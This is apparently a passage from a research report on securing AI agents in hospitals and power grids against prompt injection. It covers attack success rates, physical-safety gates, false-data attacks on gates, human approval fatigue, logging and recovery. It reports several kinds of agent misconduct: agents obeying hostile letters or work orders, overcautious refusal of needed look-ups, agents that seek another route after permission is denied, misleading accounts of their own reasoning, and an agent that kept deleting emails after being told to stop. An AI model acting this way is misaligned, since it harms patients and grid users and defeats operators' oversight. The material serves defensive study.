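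| Attacker's aim | Attempts on each design | Successes, original | Successes, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose data or hidden instructions | 70 | 9 | 3 |
| Misuse a tool | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Replace the report | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| Change the Covid-19 result through X-ray records | 50 | 24 | 10 |
| Change the Covid-19 result through visit notes | 30 | 23 | 22 |

The success rate fell from 31% to 10% for attacks through X-ray records and from 42% to 25% for those through visit notes. Seven attacks disclosed patient records under the original design, and none did after the redesign. In six of the seven tool-misuse attacks that the redesign stopped, the model still obeyed and tried to make the call, but the list blocked it.

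They hardly helped when the attacker used the visit notes to change the Covid-19 result. The report-writing agent needed those notes and had to report the result, so the attack required no extra access. Two attacks worded as doctors' notes fooled every model in both designs. Kearns suggests having ordinary software copy the result from the diagnostic tool straight into the report, but hasn't tested this.

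The redesign also made the reports more accurate. In 800 reports generated without an attack, the share that met all the accuracy criteria rose from 72.5% to 86.5%. The median report took between 5 and 72 seconds longer, depending on the model and the type of report. For four of the five models, the cost per report rose by at most 20%.

The original application was unusually weak, so a hospital with a better starting point should expect a smaller gain. Kearns made all the changes at once, so 31 of the 43 attacks that the redesign stopped can't be credited to any one control. Of the rest, the tool lists account for six and the screening for at most six. Kearns wrote the attacks, scored them alone and grouped them by aim after seeing the results. The attacks didn't adapt to the new defences.

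### What tight limits cost

An agent that can't get necessary information may give a poor answer or none. When instructed to access PHI only when strictly necessary, Claude Opus 4.8 made no unneeded look-ups, partly because it was overcautious, and it failed to make 15.4% of the identity look-ups that its tasks required. The gates' false rejection rate, the share of legitimate requests they wrongly refuse, was lower, at 1.25% when DeepSeek judged its own calls and 0.57% when Claude did. If a hospital's agents made 10,000 necessary look-ups a day, those rates would mean about 125 and 57 wrongful refusals a day.

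Staff need a way around the limits in emergencies. For example, a rule that opens records only for patients who have had an appointment at the hospital would block access to the record of an unconscious patient arriving there for the first time. Many EHRs have a "break-the-glass" function that lets staff open a record without the usual authorisation, but staff may come to use it routinely. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined one hospital's access logs and found such overrides too common to count as exceptions. A Norwegian study cited in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* found that staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records this way.

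An agent shouldn't be able to trigger the emergency override ("break the glass") itself, because a hostile letter could falsely claim an emergency. The override should be a button that only staff can press and that opens one patient's record for a short time. Lee and colleagues also recommend an override for refused calls, with a record of who used it, because staff who meet a block they can't override may look for a way around the whole system.

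Older systems may not support narrow access. SMART scopes can restrict only what passes through them, and an agent that operates an old records program through the screen can usually open whatever its user can. The hospital could put a small program between the agent and the old system to hold the login, accept requests only for the current patient, and return only the permitted fields. Someone would have to build and maintain this program for each old system. It would also have to check its own input carefully, which the PDF service in HiddenLayer's attack chain did not do.

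## Can a physical check stop a dangerous grid command?

A physical check can stop most commands that would overload a line or push a voltage out of range, regardless of what text led the agent to propose them. But it needs accurate information about the grid to do so. In one set of simulations, an attacker who falsified this information got 95% of unsafe requests past the check. A check that also read independent meters approved about 3% of them, although attacks designed to defeat it raised this to 20%.

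A physical check on a grid command is an execution gate that calculates what the command would do to the equipment. The hospital gates instead compared each call with what the task required.

### How the gate decides

TwinGridShield, the gate that Rafy proposed in August 2026, sits between the agent and the control system and works in five steps:

1. The agent proposes a typed command, which means one chosen from a fixed list with set fields to fill in. The prototype's list has four entries: change a generator's output, open a line, cut a share of the demand at one bus, or do nothing.
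2. The gate checks the form of the command, for example that the line exists and the number is in the permitted range.
3. A network twin, a computer model of the grid loaded with its current state, predicts the flows after the command.
4. The gate compares the prediction with the grid's limits.
5. If the prediction is within every limit, the gate releases the command. Otherwise it sends nothing to the equipment, lists the limits that the command would break, and refers the matter to a human operator or a separately certified controller.

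The agent has no login for the control system, so it can't go around the gate. The release rule is

G(x, a) = 1 if a is well formed and f(x, a) is in S, and 0 otherwise

where x is the current state of the grid, a is the proposed command and f(x, a) is the state that the twin predicts. S is the safe set. A state belongs to S if the network is still connected, every line and generator is within its limits, and the demand cut off is within a fixed budget. A gate for local feeders would add voltage limits.

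In the earlier three-bus example, a power station sends 150 MW to customers over three lines rated at 110 MW each. A tampered work order makes the agent propose opening the direct line. The command is well formed, but the twin predicts 150 MW on each remaining line, which exceeds the 110 MW rating, so G is 0 and the line stays closed. If the customers needed only 100 MW, G would be 1. If the direct line were already open, a command to open either of the others would fail the connection test because it would cut off the customers.

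The gate doesn't use the work order's text, so an attacker gains no advantage by wording it better. Rafy proves that no released command can take the grid outside the safe set if every command passes through the gate, the equipment executes only released commands, and the twin's predictions are exactly right. Careful engineering can satisfy the first two conditions, but no model predicts a real grid's behavior exactly.

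### What TwinGridShield stopped

Rafy tested the gate on the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test network with five generators. No language model took part. A random generator proposed the commands, and Rafy set it to choose an unsafe one 84% of the time in 500 "attacked" trials and 6% of the time in 500 ordinary ones. The attacked trials produced 421 unsafe proposals:

| Check before release | Unsafe commands released in 500 attacked trials |
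|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Format of the command only | 421 |
| Text filter | 210 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 |

The format check stopped nothing because every unsafe command was correctly formatted. The text filter caught attacks with obvious markers, such as an explicit order to override the rules, but missed disguised instructions and those in a poisoned operating procedure. Rafy chose both the attack types and the filter's markers, so the 210 doesn't measure how well a real filter would do. The 421 reflects the 84% setting, so it doesn't measure how often an agent would obey.

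The test used the same model of the grid to label commands as unsafe and to decide whether to release them, so releasing even one unsafe command would have meant a programming error. Rafy presents the result of zero unsafe releases as a check that the software follows its own rule.

A second experiment gave the gate wrong information. In one version, the demand at each bus differed from the measured value by a random amount up to a set percentage. In the other, the true rating of every line was lower than the recorded one. The table shows the share of unsafe commands that the gate released:

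| Size of the error | Demand measured wrongly | Line ratings too optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Wrong ratings did more damage because they all erred in the same direction, whereas the errors in demand partly cancelled out. Suppose the lines in the three-bus example could really carry only 88 MW, 20% less than recorded. With demand at 100 MW, the gate would still let the agent open the direct line, and both remaining lines would be 14% over their true rating:

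100 ÷ 88 ≈ 1.14

A line's recorded rating can be too high even if nobody has made a mistake, because the line can safely carry less on a hot, still day. An operator could add a margin by releasing only commands that keep flows below 80% of the recorded rating. That would prevent this overload, but it would also block a safe command on days when the lines could carry 110 MW.

The prototype couldn't help with the contractor's false voltage because its list has no command for changing a voltage, and its simplified calculation covers only the flow of power. Rafy also had to invent the line ratings, because the test network has none suited to the experiment.

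### State estimation and false data

A control centre doesn't have a meter on every part of the grid, and its meters are slightly inaccurate. State estimation software therefore combines the available readings with a model of the network to calculate the most likely voltages and flows. Operators use the result to work out what would happen if a line or generator failed, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*. A gate uses the estimated voltages and flows as x, the current state.

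In the simplified version of the calculation,

z = Hx + e

where z is the list of meter readings, x is the true state, H describes how the network turns that state into readings, and e is the meters' error. The software finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, then looks at what is left over, z − Hx̂, known as the residual. A faulty meter usually disagrees with its neighbours and makes the residual large, which sets off an alarm. Engineers call this bad-data detection.

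In a false data injection attack, someone changes several readings together so that they still agree. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, described how this defeats the alarm. If the attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any chosen error, the estimate moves by c and the residual stays the same:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

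In the three-bus grid, for example, the lines are identical, so the flow on the direct line must equal the sum of the flows on the other two. With demand at 150 MW, meters on the lines read 100, 50 and 50 MW. Changing only the first reading, to 60 MW, creates an obvious mismatch, but an attacker who reduces all three by a third gets 66.7, 33.3 and 33.3 MW, which preserve the equality and make demand appear to be 100 MW. The gate calculates that the longer path can carry 100 MW and releases the command to open the direct line. The longer path must then carry 150 MW on lines rated for 110 MW.

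Liu and colleagues found that an attacker on a simulated network with 1,122 meters could usually set one chosen value by compromising only ten of them. The attacker also has to know the grid's current connections, which change with maintenance and faults, and reach meters that are often inside guarded substations. Experienced operators may also notice that something is wrong.

Solar power has made part of this easier, because an attacker who breaks into a manufacturer's cloud platform may be able to falsify many plants' readings without entering a substation. Intruders can also reach equipment at the plants themselves. In the Polish attack of December 2025, they damaged the devices that report on each site and take remote commands, according to Poland's national cyber-incident team (CERT Polska, 2026). They didn't falsify readings, but the same access might have allowed them to.

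Wrong data can also arise by accident. On the day of the August 2003 North American blackout, the state estimator at MISO, a grid coordinator in the Midwest, gave a badly mismatched result because its model included a line that was out of service. An analyst corrected the error but forgot to switch the automatic runs back on before going to lunch. When staff restarted the estimator, it failed again because the model didn't reflect an outage on a second line, which an operator mistakenly insisted was working. MISO's tools weren't fully working again until 16:04, about two minutes before the outages began to cascade. Staff could tell something was wrong because these errors kept the estimator from finding a good solution, whereas well-made false data produces a solution that looks normal.

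### When the agent and the gate share the same evidence

If an agent uses a false estimate to conclude that a command is safe, a gate that checks the command using the same estimate will probably approve it. The gate's approval is therefore no evidence that the estimate is right.

Xia tested this on the simulated 123-bus solar feeder described earlier. The gates had access only to the operator's measurements and records, not to the feeder's true state. Each of the 1,654 test cases was a request to let a group of solar plants export more power. Xia made the requests hard to judge by adjusting them so that the highest voltage would end up just above or below the limit of 105% of nominal.

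The basic gate combined bad-data detection with a network twin that calculates voltages. With honest data, it approved 3% of unsafe requests and refused 3% of safe ones. When Xia gave an attacker control of all the data from the solar plants and full knowledge of the operator's model, the gate approved 95% of the 147 unsafe requests. The false data barely affected the alarm, because the feeder had few other measurements that could contradict the solar data.

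The table compares this gate with five alternatives:

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests refused with honest data |
|---|---|---|
| Twin with bad-data detection | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with a 0.5% voltage margin | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a 1% voltage margin | 22% | 100% |
| Twin, then a second reading from the solar plants | 94% | 3% |
| Twin, then a comparison of the estimate with independent meters | 58% | 4% |
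| Twin, then a recalculation from independent meters and a trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

A stricter limit helped only by also refusing most or all of the safe requests. Asking the solar plants again barely helped, because the attacker could repeat the same false answer.

The last two gates read customers' electricity meters, which the attacker couldn't alter. Comparing the meter readings with the estimate worked poorly because the attacker needed to falsify the voltage only slightly in a few places, and the difference was often within the meters' margin of error.

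The best gate used the meters to recalculate the outcome. It read four of them, at the points where the twin predicted the largest rise in voltage, and approved the request only if, at every point,

meter reading + predicted rise ≤ 105%

For example, the attacker might make a voltage of 104.5% appear to be 103.4%. If the request would add 0.9 percentage points, the twin predicts a safe 104.3%, but the meter check gives 105.4% and blocks the request. If a request passed this check, the gate carried out a quarter or half of it and compared the actual voltage change with the prediction before releasing the rest.

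How the gate used the readings mattered as much as having them. Xia also fed the same four readings into the state estimator, as an engineer might. When both methods were tuned to refuse similar shares of safe requests, the gate using the estimator approved 32% of unsafe requests under attack, compared with 8% for the direct meter check. The false solar data outweighed the four genuine readings, which moved the estimate only about a sixth of the way back towards the true value. Giving the solar data less weight closed most of the gap, but an operator would have to know in advance which data to distrust.

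Refusing 22% of safe requests would be a serious problem in daily use, though the figure comes from a test in which every safe request was within 1% of the limit. The meter check alone refused 56% of the safe requests that came within 0.25% of the limit and only 1% of those furthest from it. Reading the meters takes minutes, so Xia suggests reserving the check for requests with a small predicted margin. The 3.1% has a 95% confidence interval from 1.3% to 7.3%.

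### Attacks designed to beat the better gate

The attacker in those tests had prepared the false data to deceive the basic gate. Xia then let the attacker choose a different attack for each gate. The attacker knew each gate's rules and which meters it would read, but not what those meters would show.

This exposed a flaw in how the twin predicted the voltage rise. The twin used the solar plant's reported output to calculate how much power a request would add. Suppose a plant can produce 1,000 kW, the operator has limited it to 200 kW, and the twin receives a request for it to export 700 kW more. The twin should predict the effect of an extra 700 kW. But if the plant falsely reports that it is already producing 950 kW, the twin calculates that it can add only 50 kW before reaching its maximum. The predicted voltage rise is then far too small, and an accurate meter reading can't correct it.

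This kind of attack got 87% of 143 new unsafe requests past the gate that uses independent meters. The trial step didn't catch the attack because the small part of each request that the gate tried out behaved roughly as predicted.

The operator already knows the limit it has set for each plant, so the repaired twin starts from that figure and ignores the reported output. In the example, it would start from 200 kW and predict the full effect. When the reported data had not been falsified, the repair barely changed the predictions.

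After the repair, attacks chosen for this gate still got 20% of unsafe requests through, mostly by exploiting how solar inverters respond to voltage changes. Most of the approved requests would have exceeded the limit only slightly. The gate approved 1.7% of the requests that would have exceeded it by more than 0.5%. The gate that fed the meter readings into its estimator did much worse, approving 78% of all unsafe requests under attacks chosen for it.

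The 20% isn't an upper limit, because the attacker picked from only 18 prepared options in each case, and a real attacker might find better ones. But few real attackers would control every solar plant's data and also have a complete copy of the operator's model.

### Wrong records and honest mistakes

Xia's meters were independent of the solar companies, but they offer less protection if the operator's own records are wrong. Electricity networks normally use three live wires, called phases, and a small solar installation often connects to only one. If the records list the wrong phase, the twin adds the installation's power to the wrong wire. The basic gate approved 42% of unsafe requests in these cases. The meter check and trial step reduced this to 12%. They couldn't eliminate the problem because the operator uses the same records to work out which phase each meter is on.

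Mistakes can also come from other AI systems. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) simulates a rural feeder run by three AI agents, one to forecast supply and demand, one to estimate voltages and one to issue commands. Its software checks every figure the agents exchange against measurements and a simple physical model. If a command is still unsafe after the agents retry, the software calculates the smallest change that would make it safe. Correcting the command keeps the grid running when simply refusing it might leave a real problem unsolved.

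In the worst case, a unit or scaling error by the commanding agent raised the highest voltage to 106.7% of nominal. With the software in place, the highest voltage at the same step was 104.3%. Over the test days, 0.07% of all voltage values fell outside the permitted range without the software, and none did with it. Most of the benefit probably came from the correction, since simpler detectors combined with the same correction did nearly as well.

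Bahi and Masrur planted errors in the agents' messages and did not test prompt injection. Their result is still relevant to prompt injection because the software missed most messages that were out of date but consistent with one another. Like Xia's false solar data, these old figures describe a plausible grid but not its current state. However, only three of the 257 errors planted in the work of the forecasting and estimating agents led to an unsafe command being carried out.

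### Can the agent do the checking itself?

The three Claude agents in Xia's tests were more careful than the basic gate. They read the independent meters in 89–100% of cases without being told to, and false solar data alone didn't cause them to commit any violations. A simple script that relied on the estimate approved all the same unsafe requests.

The injected note about verification led to three unsafe approvals. Xia then applied the gate with independent meters to the decisions the agents had already made, and it blocked all three approvals. Across all the tests with false data or wrong phase records, the agents without the gate caused eight violations in 330 decisions on unsafe requests. The gate stopped seven of the eight and caused no new violations.

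Writing the gate's rules into the prompt didn't work as well as the gate itself. With wrong phase records, the three models together caused five violations in 69 unsafe requests without the rules and seven with them. The difference could easily be chance, but the rules showed no sign of helping. Rules short enough to state in a prompt were cruder than the gate's statistical tests, and some dangerous requests passed them.

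The agents were cautious even when a request was safe, allowing only 68–76% of the extra power, usually by approving part of it. The script combined with the gate allowed 96%. A utility might therefore get more solar power onto the grid with a simple program and a good gate than with a careful agent and no gate.

In a further experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 could use the gate as a tool. In some runs they could choose whether to call it, and in the others the grid carried out only commands that the gate had approved. When it had the choice, Haiku called the gate in 93% of cases, and Sonnet always did. Requiring the check did not reduce violations. Out of 164 unsafe requests, Haiku caused 10 violations when the check was voluntary and 12 when it was compulsory, and Sonnet caused 11 and 14. Chance could explain the small increases. Nearly all the violations came from requests that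 the gate had wrongly approved, mainly because of the phase errors, so making the agents use it more often couldn't help.

A compulsory gate is still useful. A script that never consulted the gate caused 72 violations when the check was voluntary and none when it was compulsory. The injected note was a single fixed sentence, and an attacker who kept revising it might get an agent to skip the check, as the script did. For agents that already checked carefully, the requirement reduced the safe power they released by only two to five percentage points.

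### Real grids and fast events

Neither TwinGridShield nor Xia's gate has been tested on a real utility's data, which has missing readings, delays and years of accumulated errors in the records. Xia used one feeder, and nearly all the difficult requests arose in the same part of it. A utility could start by running a gate alongside its existing controls and recording which commands it would have refused, without letting it block any.

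The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes Stormbreaker, a simulated environment for testing language models and agents on power systems. Users can change one part of the setup at a time, such as the prompt or the available tools, or make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. The department is offering it to utilities and grid operators.

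Both gates also predict only where the grid will settle after a command. They don't model the seconds before that, so they would miss fast voltage increases like those that ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, found in the Iberian blackout. The predicted final state might be safe even though the command would briefly raise the voltage enough to make a power station disconnect. The twin would have to model the station's protective equipment to predict that disconnection.

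Researchers are working on gates for these faster effects. *Power System CBFs* (2026) sets out a filter that would follow the grid's motion in real time and change a controller's command only as much as needed to keep the grid within its limits. Engineers would also have to prove in advance that the grid stays within those limits for a defined range of disturbances. That proof would depend on an accurate model, so false data and wrong records would remain a problem.

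### Several safe commands in a row

Two commands that are each safe can still do harm together. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes this problem in general software agents, where reading a file that contains passwords and sending an email may each be fine, but doing one after the other can leak the passwords. A check applied to each step separately can't detect this.

The three-bus grid has the same weakness. With demand at 100 MW, an agent could safely open either the direct line or the line from bus 1 to bus 2, because the remaining path can carry the full load. If the gate checks commands to open both lines against the same snapshot of the grid, it will release both, and the customers at bus 3 will lose their supply. To prevent this, the gate should handle one command at a time and update its estimate of the grid before it checks the next.

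An attacker could still use up the grid's spare capacity through a series of commands that each pass the check. Once the direct line is open, the remaining two lines are within their ratings, but a fault on either one would cut off bus 3. The gate could also apply the N-1 rule, refusing any command that would leave the grid unable to survive the loss of one more line. In this small example, that would stop the attack but would also prevent the operator from taking any of the three lines out of service for repairs. Rafy and Xia each tested only single requests, so their results don't show how well a gate handles a series of requests.

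### Commands that are safe but unauthorised

A network twin can calculate whether a command would overload a line, but not whether an authorized person wanted it. Rafy acknowledges that TwinGridShield doesn't check whether an operator's purpose is legitimate. The gate permits load shedding within a fixed budget because operators sometimes need it. A malicious work order could therefore make an agent cut off customers when there is plenty of electricity, and the gate would release the command if it stayed within that budget.

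Closing a line is a more dangerous example. TwinGridShield's list doesn't include this command, but a working system would probably need it. A repair crew might be working on a line when the twin predicts that closing it would reduce the load on neighbouring lines. Only the control room's record of who is working where could show that the command might kill someone.

A separate check is therefore needed on whether the agent has permission to act. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes one built for an assistant connected to a model of Greece's transmission grid. Software outside the language model allows only listed tools, limits how many steps the agent can take, and holds any action with external effects until an operator approves it. Each approval works once, and only for the same user, session, tool and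 exact values.

Mylonas and colleagues ran 118 tasks three times on each of four language models, for 1,416 runs in total. The tasks included requests and measurement data written to mislead the agent. No action that needed approval went ahead without it. When they tested one of the models without the protective software, all 45 runs that should have needed approval went ahead without it. This was expected, since nothing was left to stop them, but it confirms that the protection came from the software and not from the model's caution. The checks added 12 to 16 milliseconds to each request.

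The system doesn't command the real Greek grid, and it doesn't refuse an approved action because of its physical effect. A utility would need to check both that a command was safe for the equipment and that someone entitled to order it had approved it. In the tests, a program played the operator and approved the agent's proposals. In three of 60 ordinary approval tasks in the main test, the agent asked for approval to act on one line when the operator had named two, and a real operator would have had to notice the difference.

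## What do human approval, logs and fallback procedures add?

Human approval can stop a misled agent if the person can see what is wrong with a request and is still paying attention, but often one of these conditions fails. In one test with 1,053 people, fewer than one in seven refused a dangerous command. Better approval screens and fewer requests help, but some bad actions will still get through. Logs then help a hospital or grid operator work out what the agent did, and fallback procedures let staff carry on without it.

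### How often people catch a bad request

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked for permission to run commands. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the requests, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Researchers call this decline approval fatigue. People who have approved dozens of harmless requests stop reading the next one closely.

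Anthropic had an interest in a low figure because it was promoting an automatic checker that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no project of their own to protect. But the product's real users approve 97% of permission requests too, though most of those are probably safe.

Asking people for approval less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assistant's task, such as reading private messages, though no attacker was involved. People who had to approve every action let 40% of the overreach through.

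Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" 81% of the time. They then saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but let 60% of the overreach through, mostly by approving it themselves. Yan added some people to this group later without random assignment, and the sessions were too short to show much about fatigue.

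Clinicians also defer to wrong advice. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Clinicians could come to trust a hospital agent in the same way if it is right for months before it first follows malicious instructions in a letter.

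*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar result from a simulated study of 223 health professionals, whose diagnoses were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none. It adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to check.

However, doctors don't always copy what an AI suggests. A real-world randomised trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors with a chatbot's help and the notes of doctors without it. The trial didn't test whether doctors would catch a planted falsehood.

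Comparable figures for control-room operators are hard to find. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in grid control rooms as still at an early stage. One of the first such tools, GridOptions, offers operators a set of plans for relieving overloaded lines. Choosing between plans might take more thought than approving a single one, but a plan based on false data would still look sound.

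### What the approver has to see

Even an attentive person can't catch a problem that the screen doesn't show. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into the report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what the report contains.

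Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers. Each person used one screen and made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests:

| What the screen contained | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
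| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last step, which only reorganised those facts, may have made no difference. After adjustment, the 95% interval for its effect ran from about 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more.

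Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. Staff would probably be less suspicious, because they would see one attack among thousands of requests rather than one in every two.

The combined statement also depends on the software that produces it. In a separate test, the monitoring program behind the fourth screen detected 89.2% of 120 violations. The approver would get no useful statement about the violations it missed. When the program could block actions itself, the share of harmful actions that went ahead fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent.

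Many approval requests still show only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported file incidents. In 80 of those 105, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed the command but not its effect. Someone who approves a request to run a script, for example, approves whatever the script contains.

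The next table applies these findings to two invented cases. In the first, the agent has obeyed the white text in the referral letter. In the second, a work order has led an agent to propose opening the direct line on the three-bus grid when demand is 100 MW. A physical check that covers only line ratings would pass that command.

| Part of the screen | Record export | Switching command |
|---|---|---|
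| **Bad screen:** the agent's summary | "Send the requested results to the referring practice?" | "Open the line to clear the diagnostic code, as agreed?" |
| **Good screen:** exact action | Email one attachment to an address that isn't registered to the practice | Open the direct line from bus 1 to bus 3 |
| Predicted effect | Discloses the results of four patients, only one of whom the letter is about | Puts 100 MW on each remaining line (limit 110 MW); a fault on either would cut off bus 3 |
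| User's original request | Answer the letter with an appointment and a summary of this patient's results | Prepare the settings for maintenance on a voltage regulator |
| Outside text the agent had read | The referral letter, with the white text made visible | The contractor's notes; the control room's system holds no approval |
| Can staff undo it? | No | Yes, after checking that no crew is working on the line |

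An attacker can influence the wording of the bad screens because the agent wrote it after reading the attacker's text. Ordinary software should produce the good screens. It can take the recipient from the tool call, the number of patients from labels on the data, and the power flows from the network twin. The switching screen should also show the age and source of the readings, because old or false readings can make the prediction wrong.

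The approval should cover only what the person saw. If the recipient or the line changes afterwards, Hossain and colleagues recommend checking again.

### Which actions need a person

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say the people who design or run the system should decide when an agent needs human approval. If the agent decided, a letter containing malicious instructions could cause it to skip approval. The agencies advise classifying actions by their likely impact and by how easily staff could reverse them.

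An agent needs human approval to send records to a new address, because nobody can reliably get them back. It also needs approval to send a command to thousands of solar inverters, even if each change is easy to reverse, because the command could affect the grid before anyone reacts. It doesn't need approval each time it opens the current patient's chart or drafts a letter.

In practice, an action can be reversed only if someone notices it. A false allergy entry or a wrong relay setting is quick to correct but easy to miss, so someone who can check against an independent source should approve changes to allergy records and relay settings.

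*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a reviewer about every risky action can be less safe than asking rarely, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. If a hospital's agent made 400 tool calls a day, reviewing them all would take about 3.7 hours at 33 seconds each, which is roughly the median for Hossain and colleagues' best screen. Reviewing only the 20 most serious would take 11 minutes.

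Software should refuse some requests without asking a person to approve them. For example, a clinic's letter-reading agent never needs to export 5,000 charts, so software can block it from doing so. Anthropic's checker similarly blocks sending secrets outside the organisation, and a user who wants to do it has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

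*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents often look for another way to do something when someone denies them permission. An agent that can't email a file might put it in a shared folder instead. The system should therefore pause the whole task after a serious refusal. The study also suggests telling staff in each permission request whether they could undo the action.

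### What a log should record

A useful log entry allows an investigator to work out why the agent made a tool call. It should include the time, the agent's identity, the person it was working for, its task, the exact call and the result. It should also identify the outside documents in the agent's context and record what any gate or approver decided.

An access log with only the account, the record and the time would reveal little. In the referral-letter case, it would show only that the hospital's letter agent had opened a chart, which it does routinely. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe the same problem with a hypothetical procurement agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because every action is recorded under a trusted agent's identity.

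Recording the purpose makes such an attack easier to spot. Software could compare each chart the agent opens with the referral it is working on, and raise an alarm if they don't match.

The agent shouldn't write this record itself. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their reasoning or concealed failures. A separate program should record the actual calls, and the agencies recommend giving agents no write access to the logs. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

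Investigators can't always fill gaps in a log by running the agent again, because the same prompt may lead to a different action. But a log that includes letters and test results contains patient data, so the hospital has to restrict access to it.

### The audit gap that Epic found

Epic found the MyChart flaws by testing its software with Claude Mythos. In some configurations, the flaws could let outsiders view records without an audit entry. According to PYMNTS, the company wanted to know how attackers might use open-source AI agents to reach confidential records.

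Stirling Martin, Epic's chief security officer, didn't say whether someone could also have altered records undetected, according to Infobae's *Una IA de Anthropic descubre fallas en un sistema de salud* (2026). Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, said the company had paused hundreds of projects and the security work would take about six more weeks. A day later, a spokeswoman said the development schedule hadn't changed since August. Neither Faulkner nor the company reported a breach. Epic didn't disclose exactly what the bugs were, according to SC Media's *Epic pauses product development amid cybersecurity concerns*.

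The flaws could hamper the investigation of a prompt injection, though they weren't prompt injections themselves. A hospital uses its audit trail to work out whose records an intruder opened. If entries may be missing, the lack of an entry doesn't prove that a record stayed private. A separate log of the agent's tool calls would give investigators something to compare with the audit trail. The log wouldn't help them find an intruder who used the portal without going through the agent.

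### Working without the agent

If staff suspect that an agent is following hostile instructions, they should revoke its credentials in the systems that check them, because telling the agent to stop may not work. Yan describes a safety researcher's agent that began deleting emails from her inbox although she had told it to confirm first, and did not stop when she told it to.

Staff can revoke an agent's access more easily if each agent has its own identity, because disabling a shared account stops every agent that uses it. Some systems accept an access token until it expires, even after someone has revoked the agent's right to renew it, so an agent with a one-hour token could keep opening charts for most of that hour. Staff also have to cancel any scheduled routines, queued emails and pending commands.

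If the agent only answered letters, clerks can answer them by hand. Choosing a fallback is harder if the hospital can't trust its records. Downtime procedures typically rely on paper forms and a read-only copy of recent charts, but that copy may contain the same false entries. Shutting down the whole EHR would also delay care for every patient. If the log identifies the affected charts, it would usually be safer to keep the EHR running, mark those charts and check the disputed facts with the patients.

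Restoring a backup could also do more harm than good. Suppose an agent made 40 false entries over two weeks. Restoring the whole system to its earlier state would remove them, but it would also erase two weeks of genuine test results and prescriptions. If the system had kept the previous values, staff could instead reverse the 40 entries individually.

A grid operator can disconnect an agent without interrupting the power supply, because equipment can usually hold its last settings. Operators should check those settings against their own records, since the agent's last command may have been harmful. If they can't trust SCADA either, crews may have to operate switches by hand at the substations, as engineers did in Ukraine in 2015. This isn't practical for thousands of rooftop inverters, which need a safe default, such as a fixed export limit that applies whenever they lose contact with the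 operator.

### What staff need to rehearse

Staff may lose the skills for manual work if an agent normally does it. Mitchell and colleagues draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "irony of automation": the more a system does, the less prepared its operators are to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people through oversight work, training them to recognise fatigue and preserving their practical skills.

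A clinic could practise its fallback procedures by working without its agent one day a month, and grid crews could practise switching by hand without the control network. Both should also practise revoking an agent's credentials during a busy shift and measure how long its tool calls continue afterwards. A hospital could add a false entry to a test patient's chart, then see whether staff can find and correct every copy.

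Approvers need testing as well. An organisation could occasionally send them a fake harmful request that cannot take effect, and count how many refuse it. If only about 5% do, as in the later part of Anthropic's sessions, the approval step adds delay but very little safety. The organisation should then move the check into software or remove the agent's permission.

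## Should agents have this access at all, and who is answerable?

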